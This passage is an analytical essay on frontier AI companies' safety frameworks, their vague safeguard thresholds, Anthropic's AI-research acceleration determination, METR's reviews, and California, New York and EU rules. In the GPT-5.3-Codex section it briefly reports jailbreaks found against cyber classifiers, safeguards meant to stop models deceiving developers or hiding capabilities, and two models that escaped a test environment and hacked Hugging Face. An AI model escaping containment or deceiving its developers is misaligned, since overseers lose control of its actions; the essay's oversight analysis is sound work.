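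The study's only perfect score also went to a process requirement. Anthropic received 100 percent for specifying how often it would repeat its tests, measured in both calendar time and the computing power used in training. Companies seem to find it much easier to commit to a testing schedule than to a specific result.

### Measured against what?

A threshold also needs a baseline, and companies often choose one that makes the result hard to interpret. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes most frameworks for comparing a new model with existing AI rather than with what people could do without AI. Suppose 10 percent of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and each new model raises this share by 5 percentage points. After six models, 40 percent can complete it, although no model was much more dangerous than the last. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline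 for biology avoids this problem.

The same paper points out that companies often do not specify who is using the model. A model that cannot help a novice break into a well-defended network might be very useful to an expert, so two evaluators who tested it with different users could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

Some companies also measure their safeguards against those of competitors. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI has a similar provision for "marginal risk". This reasoning is sound for a single company, because strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But if every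 company reasons this way, the least careful company determines how strict the others' safeguards are.

Under such clauses, a safeguard that fails the standard in March could pass in April because a competitor released something worse. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds are often "incomparable or unauditable", which lets a company justify its pace of release while claiming that its commitments are similar to its competitors'.

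### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks, not their practices. This matters most for OpenAI, whose framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but does not specifically require the company to publish it. OpenAI may have strict numerical thresholds in its internal reports and still deserve its score of 10 percent. A company can also write an impressive framework and ignore it. The study therefore supports the conclusion that outsiders cannot find the thresholds in the frameworks, but not that the companies have none.

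The scores also reflect whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality. A company that promised to stop at least half of all attempts to get help with a biological weapon could score well for giving a number, even though that threshold would be far too low. High scores on these criteria would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Low scores are better evidence of vagueness, because a company cannot have committed to a precise standard that it has not written down.

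Scoring also involved judgment. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored the governance criteria, and two more checked those scores instead of producing their own. The study therefore does not show how often independent scorers would agree. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25 and 50 percent is not always sharp, and they publish their reasons and the relevant quotations so that readers can disagree.

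In at least one case, the score does not match the reasons given. Meta received 0 percent for numerical capability thresholds, yet the summary of its framework lists more clearly quantitative thresholds among its strengths. One such mismatch hardly affects the overall picture, but it is a reason to give little weight to differences of a few points.

The rankings are similarly fragile. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5, because it also considered matters such as safety research. The finding about numerical safeguards is much more robust, because a one-step change on the scale could reverse the order of two companies but could not turn ten scores of 0 into clear passes.

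xAI may be an exception. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, credited xAI with "quantitative thresholds". Stelling and colleagues, however, gave xAI 10 percent for numerical capability thresholds and 0 percent for numerical safeguard thresholds. The two groups may have counted different things, since xAI does give figures for deaths and economic damage. The institute also complained that xAI did not specify what it would do if a model crossed a threshold, so even on the more generous reading, xAI had quantified its thresholds but not its safeguards.

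### What changed in later versions

While Stelling and colleagues were working, Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks and made them less specific. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version replaced the 2020–2024 comparison with "historical rates" and dropped the example of doubling. xAI's final version omitted specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before the final version, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

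Neither company clearly justified dropping a number, so outsiders could not tell whether it had a good reason, such as learning that the test behind the number was poor, or just wanted more freedom. They could notice the change only because the earlier text was specific.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all published new versions since the study. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assessed the versions in force in early June, and gave these grades for safety frameworks:

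| Company | Version assessed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2, April 2026 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | C |
| Meta | 2, April 2026 | C- |
| xAI | August 2025 | D |

The reviewers found that thresholds were still "rarely quantitative". They recommended that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each make their thresholds measurable or quantitative. Like Stelling and colleagues, they also credited Google DeepMind for using RAND's security levels.

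This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's reviewers decided the grades themselves, but they could weight the indicators as they liked, and they gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- although neither has published a framework. A letter grade is therefore even weaker evidence about numerical thresholds than the overall percentages are.

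OpenAI's framework has not changed since the study, so its scores from that study still apply. Meta's new version covers loss of control over AI systems, which the old one did not mention. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework that, like xAI's and OpenAI's frameworks, uses numbers to define severity. The risks it covers include incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

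Since Stelling and colleagues scored it, Anthropic's main policy has probably become easier to hold the company to in one respect and harder in another. The scored version required that attackers be "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently, which is harder to test than the current comparison with Anthropic's first classifiers. But it also included a commitment to pause, for which Anthropic received 50 percent and which it has since dropped.

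## What happened when companies applied these standards to real models?

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a weapons threshold. The standard for those safeguards had no pass mark. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. That threshold includes a number, but even researchers who had seen Anthropic's private data could not say with confidence when the company had reached it.

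### The safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. A careful reader of the policy could have predicted that doubt would lead to safeguards, but not which model would be the first to raise it.

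OpenAI made a similar choice two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In both cases the company was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, assumed as a precaution that it had, and then had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's standard for preventing misuse had seven parts. The central one required red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to "consistently" extract information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic said it had deliberately not specified the hours of red-teaming, the testers' level of access or any pass-fail criteria, because a principled pass mark would depend on other factors, such as how well the company monitors use and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks.

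That reasoning is partly right. A jailbreak that works for an hour is much less dangerous than one that works for a month, so a pass mark for the classifiers alone could be misleading. But Anthropic could have set one for all the layers together, such as a limit on how many dangerous answers a skilled attacker can collect before the company cuts them off.

Another part of the standard came closer to this by requiring Anthropic to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show the system was operating within the accepted range of risk. If the company had published that evidence in advance, outsiders could have compared it with the results. Anthropic promised in the policy to release key materials about evaluation and deployment, with sensitive information removed, but the policy did not specifically require those materials to include this evidence.

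What Anthropic had described publicly, in October 2024, was the planned design. There would be four layers:

- access controls that vary with the type of user;
- classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time;
- slower monitoring, in which a small model flags suspicious material and a stronger one examines it;
- procedures for detecting and patching new jailbreaks.

The description was explicitly non-binding. It gave outsiders a good idea of what Anthropic was building but no figure for how often an attack could succeed.

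Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the evidence was enough to meet the standard. They worked from a Safeguards Report, in which the company's own staff argued that it was. Before going ahead, the two executives had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The policy allowed for outside feedback but didn't give outsiders a vote on the decision.

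The classifiers they found sufficient in 2025 are now the minimum for later models. This makes later reviews easier to check, but it does not show that the original level was high enough.

Some evidence also suggests that the safeguards did not always work as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post by ai.rud.is for cybersecurity readers, says Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company raised its past assessment of that risk, though to no higher than "low". The gap must have opened by September 2025, while the 2025 policy was in force. That policy required Anthropic to monitor its safeguards and review their performance "on a reasonable cadence", but a gap can evidently last a long time under such a requirement.

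### The footnote of May 14

Eight days before the activation, Anthropic changed the security half of the standard in what it called a minor revision. The old text excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

The change is larger than it sounds because the policy defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill, so an engineer with no talent for espionage counts as sophisticated if they can request access to one of those systems.

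So after May 14, Anthropic could meet the standard even if its security would not have stopped the employees best placed to steal the weights. It may still have had good protection against them. Its 2024 plans included approval by more than one person and only temporary access to the weights, and in the revised footnote it promised further improvements. But it no longer needed any of this to meet the standard.

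Anthropic's main defense was that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to biological harm, but that argument would have been just as good a year earlier. The timing raises the suspicion that the company changed the requirement because its security was about to be measured against it. The revision turned a failure into a pass if Anthropic's security would have failed the old requirement, and otherwise made no practical difference. Outsiders could compare the two versions and see that the requirement had become easier, but the comparison could not show them whether Anthropic would have met the old one.

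Anthropic did put a figure on one requirement in the security standard, expecting to need roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work. An auditor could check that percentage quickly, but a company can meet it and still leave a server exposed.

### What counts as doubling the pace of research

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is much more exact than its thresholds for weapons, though it took several versions to get there. The lower of the two research thresholds in the 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

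Version 3.0 replaced both thresholds two weeks later. It referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher becomes twice as productive. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities improving twice as fast.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress would mean. If, in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement.

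The two readings require very different speed-ups. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient for a combined 81-fold gain. That means tripling three times in a year instead of once, so algorithmic research has to go three times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated the required acceleration at two to three times. Because AI help does not supply the computing power researchers need for experiments, she calculated that their labor would have to become four to nine times as productive at the start, and perhaps ten times by now because the easier ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Anthropic would therefore have passed the threshold easily on the productivity reading, but the result was close on the reading it chose.

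The company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress, compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The second way also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

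### How close Anthropic was in July

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already argued in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions.

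The next report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of July 15. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the report's public wording with the private version, which METR had read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

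METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" described this more informatively than "less than two".

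METR was right about the wording. A reader told that the factor is below 2 could reasonably imagine 1.3, and nobody can distinguish 1.97 from 2 with data this uncertain. The two organizations were closer on the conclusion than the criticism suggests. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at both leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

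On the same day, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

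The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table compares it with the other estimates.

| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from a leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's main estimate from the index, November | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
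| METR's range under other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The policy requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be "plausible", so Anthropic met that condition fairly comfortably, though the doubling condition was harder.

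The policy sets a threshold of 2 but does not specify which index to use, which models to include, or how sure Anthropic must be, so the threshold is an incomplete acceptance criterion. Depending on those choices, the estimate falls anywhere from well below the threshold to well above it. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the apparent doubling came partly from an error in the baseline.

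Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her colleagues' estimate supports her if "about twice" is enough. A stricter reader could note that 1.9 is less than 2 and that much of the interval is lower still. Using a number at least narrowed the dispute, because nobody had to ask what "significantly" meant, as they would with the biological thresholds. A more exact protocol could settle most of the remaining disagreement.

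### Meeting the threshold by expectation

Anthropic announced its decision in filings for its planned share sale. In the first, on October 26, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it wrote that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this decision on its overall pace and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

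A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner observed that the two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's overall pace.

One good reason to let a forecast trigger safeguards is that benchmark scores are available only after the research that produced a model is over, so a company that waits for them will always act late. This is a practical concern, because Anthropic admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. If the company had insisted on observed data, it could probably have argued for several more months that 1.9 was below the threshold of 2.

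But a forecast is harder for anyone else to check. Zinner noted that the filing names no future models and gives no date or figure for the expected acceleration. The material METR could not publish also included forecasts for future models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated purpose of removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

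That purpose is legitimate, and arguably a safety measure, since a cautious company should not publish a recipe for faster AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a condition of it, though he wanted fewer of them. He suggested that Congress should demand the full report. He also pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when the scores of internal models are included. An outsider could therefore neither have predicted the date of Anthropic's decision nor checked it afterward without help from METR.

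### What the decision required

Once Anthropic meets this threshold, its policy commits it to five things:

- complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings;
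- become better at finding jailbreaks in its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties;
- publish Risk Reports on the progress of this work, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outsider.

Reviewers could check several of these, for instance by picking a training run at random and asking for its logs. But the policy does not set a share of suspicious acts that the AI searching the logs must catch, or define a measure for "unprecedented levels of security". The bug bounty comparison is the clearest of the five, and by its own account Anthropic had achieved it a month before declaring the threshold met. It had launched the moonshot projects by April. The determination therefore mostly committed Anthropic to finish work it had already begun.

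The 2025 policy would have required more, on paper. Its higher research threshold was a "dramatic acceleration" in the rate of effective scaling, which resembles the current threshold. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to have at least ASL-4 security, meant to prevent states from stealing the weights, and expected to have to argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had never worked out ASL-4 in detail, so reviewers could not have tested compliance very precisely, but they could still have asked the clear question of whether a foreign intelligence service could steal the model.

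Version 3.4 moves that question into its industry-wide recommendations, which call for security at roughly RAND's fourth level. They also call for a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access", specifically including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The May 2025 footnote had left these people out. Anthropic now considers protection against them necessary at this level of capability, but it commits itself only to logging and analyzing what they do.

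*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who led the redesign, defends the move away from hard commitments. It argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

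The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. If they justify continuing largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve.

Outside review has become a larger part of the process, although the terms have varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but did not use it, and made no redactions. In the November studies, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Under version 3.4, formal reviewers must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to publish their criticism. They assess the reasoning and can recommend changes, but their disagreement does not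 stop a release.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points in the August report but kept its conclusions. Without a stated level of acceptable risk, neither he nor Anthropic could show whether a concession should have changed the result.

The wording of the November decision also leaves it unclear whether a separate clause on external review applies. The clause requires a full external review whenever a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Anthropic has concluded that its overall progress meets the threshold but that its newest released model does not. Read literally, this could mean that no model yet triggers the clause. The broader plan for outside review at the threshold should still apply, but it omits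 some of the clause's details, such as which redactions reviewers must examine. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's six-month limit.

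## Do AI laws and codes supply the missing test?

California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules for the safety frameworks of the largest AI developers, but none of them specifies how good a model's safeguards must be. California can fine a company that breaks its own framework, and New York will be able to do so from January 1, 2027. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define measurable criteria in advance, but they choose the values for those criteria themselves. The Senate committee's draft on autonomous weapons would write an existing review into law, also without defining the terms that the review leaves open.

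| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safeguard standard | The company | The company | The company |
| Must it be measurable? | No | No, but the framework must go into detail | The risk tiers must be |
| Who checks | The Attorney General; a state emergency office receives reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission's AI Office |
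| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Under the AI Act, 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published in July 2025; companies choose whether to sign |

### California's SB 53

The full duties of California's SB 53 apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. The topics include the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews whether those safeguards are adequate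 before releasing a model.

A company must therefore describe its approach to safeguards, but the law sets no minimum and does not require a number. A company could probably cover the topic by promising "appropriate" safeguards in its framework after a review by senior staff.

The law does define severity in numbers. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the definition sets no limit on how likely the incident may be.

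The legislature thought about testability when it decided who the law should cover. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, and must aim to make them verifiable by outsiders. The law has no similar clause about safeguards.

Several other duties are easy to check. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The justification requirement addresses a real problem, since Google DeepMind and xAI had both dropped numbers from their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

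Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation. Legislators first proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that aligned the act with California's law. The amendments may have made the duties clearer to companies, but they did not make the safeguard standard more specific, because California's law leaves companies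 to specify it themselves.

The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same ten topics almost word for word. It is slightly more demanding because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, rather than how it "approaches" them. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level.

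The biggest difference is that New York will have a dedicated office that can make rules. The office could decide, for example, that "in detail" means a company must publish the efficacy threshold for each safeguard. OpenAI's framework requires such thresholds but doesn't require the company to publish them. A rule like this would let outsiders compare each threshold with the test results.

The office would find it harder to decide what the threshold should be. The act allows rules that implement its provisions, and the additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication. A company could plausibly argue that a minimum standard for safeguards exceeds that authority.

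### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. The safety and security chapter of Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting described the code as a voluntary tool in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A company that does not sign must still meet the act's obligations another way.

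The chapter comes closer to an acceptance criterion than either American law. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the company estimates each systemic risk and compares the estimate with risk tiers and acceptance criteria that it defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. The company is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

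This gives the Code two features that SB 53 lacks. The company must set its criteria before it decides on a release, so it can't simply loosen them when a model does badly. The Code also has a "stop" outcome, like "Do not develop or field the system" in the Pentagon's flow chart.

But the Code does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. CSET notes that providers determine this themselves and that their tolerance may vary. One company could therefore release a model while another had to hold back an equally dangerous model with equally good safeguards, and both would be following the Code.

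This leaves much open. Suppose a company places a model in its second biological tier if the model raises the share of novices who complete a laboratory exercise by at least 20 percentage points. The hypothetical model that the two reviewers disagreed about earlier raised the share by 15 points, so it would stay below the tier. Its successor raised it by 40 points and would reach it. The reviewers would no longer need to argue about what counts as "meaningful" assistance, though they might still disagree about the statistical uncertainty. But another company could set its threshold at 50 points, which neither model would reach.

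Measurable tiers also don't settle how well the safeguards must work. Since the tiers are based on capabilities, they mainly make it clearer when safeguards are required. METR's template for an earlier draft of the Code, which has sample wording that companies could adapt, defines an unacceptable tier as one where the risk would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". A company that used this wording could measure exactly when a model reached the tier and still have no way to tell whether its safeguards were "adequate".

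OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it uses for the EU Code. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers better suited to monitoring after release.

OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but the published descriptions contain no performance figures. The second biological tier repeats the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance" from the High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. As in that framework, test scores chosen in advance help OpenAI decide whether a model has reached a tier but do not settle the question. OpenAI will not release a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels unless it adds safeguards that "sufficiently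 minimize" the risk, but it gives no figure for either term.

OpenAI may still be meeting the Code, because its full framework may contain figures that the summary omits. Companies that sign the Code must also give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before placing the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. European officials may therefore be able to check a model against numbers that the public never sees.

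The Code doesn't provide for fines, but the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. For a company with $10 billion in worldwide turnover, the maximum would be $300 million. The Commission could perhaps argue that a company with a very lax criterion was failing in its basic duty to mitigate systemic risks. But it would have to base that argument on the general wording of the act, because the Code sets no minimum.

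### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a dispute began over whether OpenAI had broken its own framework. On February 5, 2026, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. For the first time, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level.

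The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune). The group argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against misalignment for a model at this level, and that OpenAI did not seem to have them. These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

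OpenAI had addressed the issue in a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company wrote that it had "recently realized" its framework was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring these safeguards for internal use of any model with High cyber capability. It had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

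So OpenAI's defense depends on what the framework meant and on what the model could do. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the framework, which lists a report on misalignment as a potential response for models that can carry out long plans on their own. But OpenAI acknowledged that a reader could understand the rule the stricter way, and it promised to clarify the rule in a future version, which it does not seem to have published yet.

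The second point is just as hard to check. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitutes and on the judgment of its own experts. The system card's evidence is mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks on computer networks, and a US government team found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside company's test of multi-stage attacks. Two reviewers could read the system card and disagree about whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy.

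It is much clearer that OpenAI lacked some of the safeguards the stricter reading would require. It monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact and conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether the requirement applied.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument revived in July, after two newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a review and a technical report, but mentioned no enforcement action over the February release. The July incident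 is weak evidence about that release, because what newer models did on their own does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

The system card also gives detailed test results without a pass mark. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one layer of the cyber safeguards and found six jailbreaks that worked on every prompt in a sample of six. The UK's AI Security Institute developed its own jailbreak in only about 10 hours. OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks were "not blocking" for the release, partly because its other layers could still catch an attacker. That decision may be right, but neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's framework specifies how many such jailbreaks would be too many, so readers can't tell from the results whether the model passed.

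### What counts as a violation?

The GPT-5.3-Codex case raises questions that SB 53 does not answer, including whether an ambiguous framework means what the company intended or what a reasonable reader would understand. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, but only from its ban on misleading statements. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework could still be liable for failing to comply with it.

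The law also does not define what counts as a single violation. A company that used a model internally for 60 days without a safeguard that its framework requires could be fined up to $1 million if the whole period counts as one violation, or up to $60 million if each day counts separately.

It may even be unclear which document SB 53 makes binding. Fortune treated the Preparedness Framework as the binding one, but OpenAI now uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. That framework is undated, so readers cannot tell from it which of the two applied in February. If the newer framework was already in use, breaking the Preparedness Framework would not by itself have violated SB 53's duty to comply.

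In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and described its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Separating the documents lets a company try out ambitious commitments without risking a fine each time it misses one, but the duty to comply may not cover its strictest promises. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to those promises, although good faith would be a defense.

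### Why a vaguer promise is harder to break

The law firm Davis Polk observed that SB 53 creates an additional compliance risk because companies must follow the practices they describe. More precise descriptions increase that risk. If a company promises that its classifiers will stop 99 percent of harmful requests, and they stop 98 percent in tests, it has broken its framework. If another company promises only "robust" classifiers, and they stop 80 percent, its safeguards are much worse, but the Attorney General would have to prove that 80 percent is not robust.

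A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to replace its number with an adjective. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the change and a justification. The justification could be reasonable, since safeguards are hard to measure and a single figure can mislead.

There is little evidence so far that the law has made companies' commitments vaguer. Their frameworks were already vague when SaferAI scored them in 2025. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the commitment was in its voluntary policy. Some companies may also value precise promises because these help them earn the trust of customers and regulators.

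New York's requirement for detail could weaken the incentive if the state's new office interprets "detail" strictly. The EU Code addresses the incentive more directly, because a signatory that defines its tiers too vaguely to measure has broken its commitment. But a company that must give a number and is free to choose it has a reason to choose one it is sure to meet.

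## Is there a good case for leaving the standard open?

An open standard can be the better choice when few cases will arise, when they differ widely, or when the technology changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. All three conditions partly hold for autonomous weapons and frontier AI models. But an open standard works only if somebody suitable supplies the missing content later, so the case for it depends on who makes the decisions and whether other people can learn from them.

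### Rules and standards

Legal scholars call a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content before people act, and a standard if a judge or official settles it afterward. For example, "Do not drive faster than 90 kilometers an hour" is a rule, while "Do not drive unreasonably fast" is a standard, because drivers must guess what a court would consider unreasonable.

Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to study the problem first. Standards usually take more effort to use, because everyone who wants to comply, and every official who applies them, must work out what they require.

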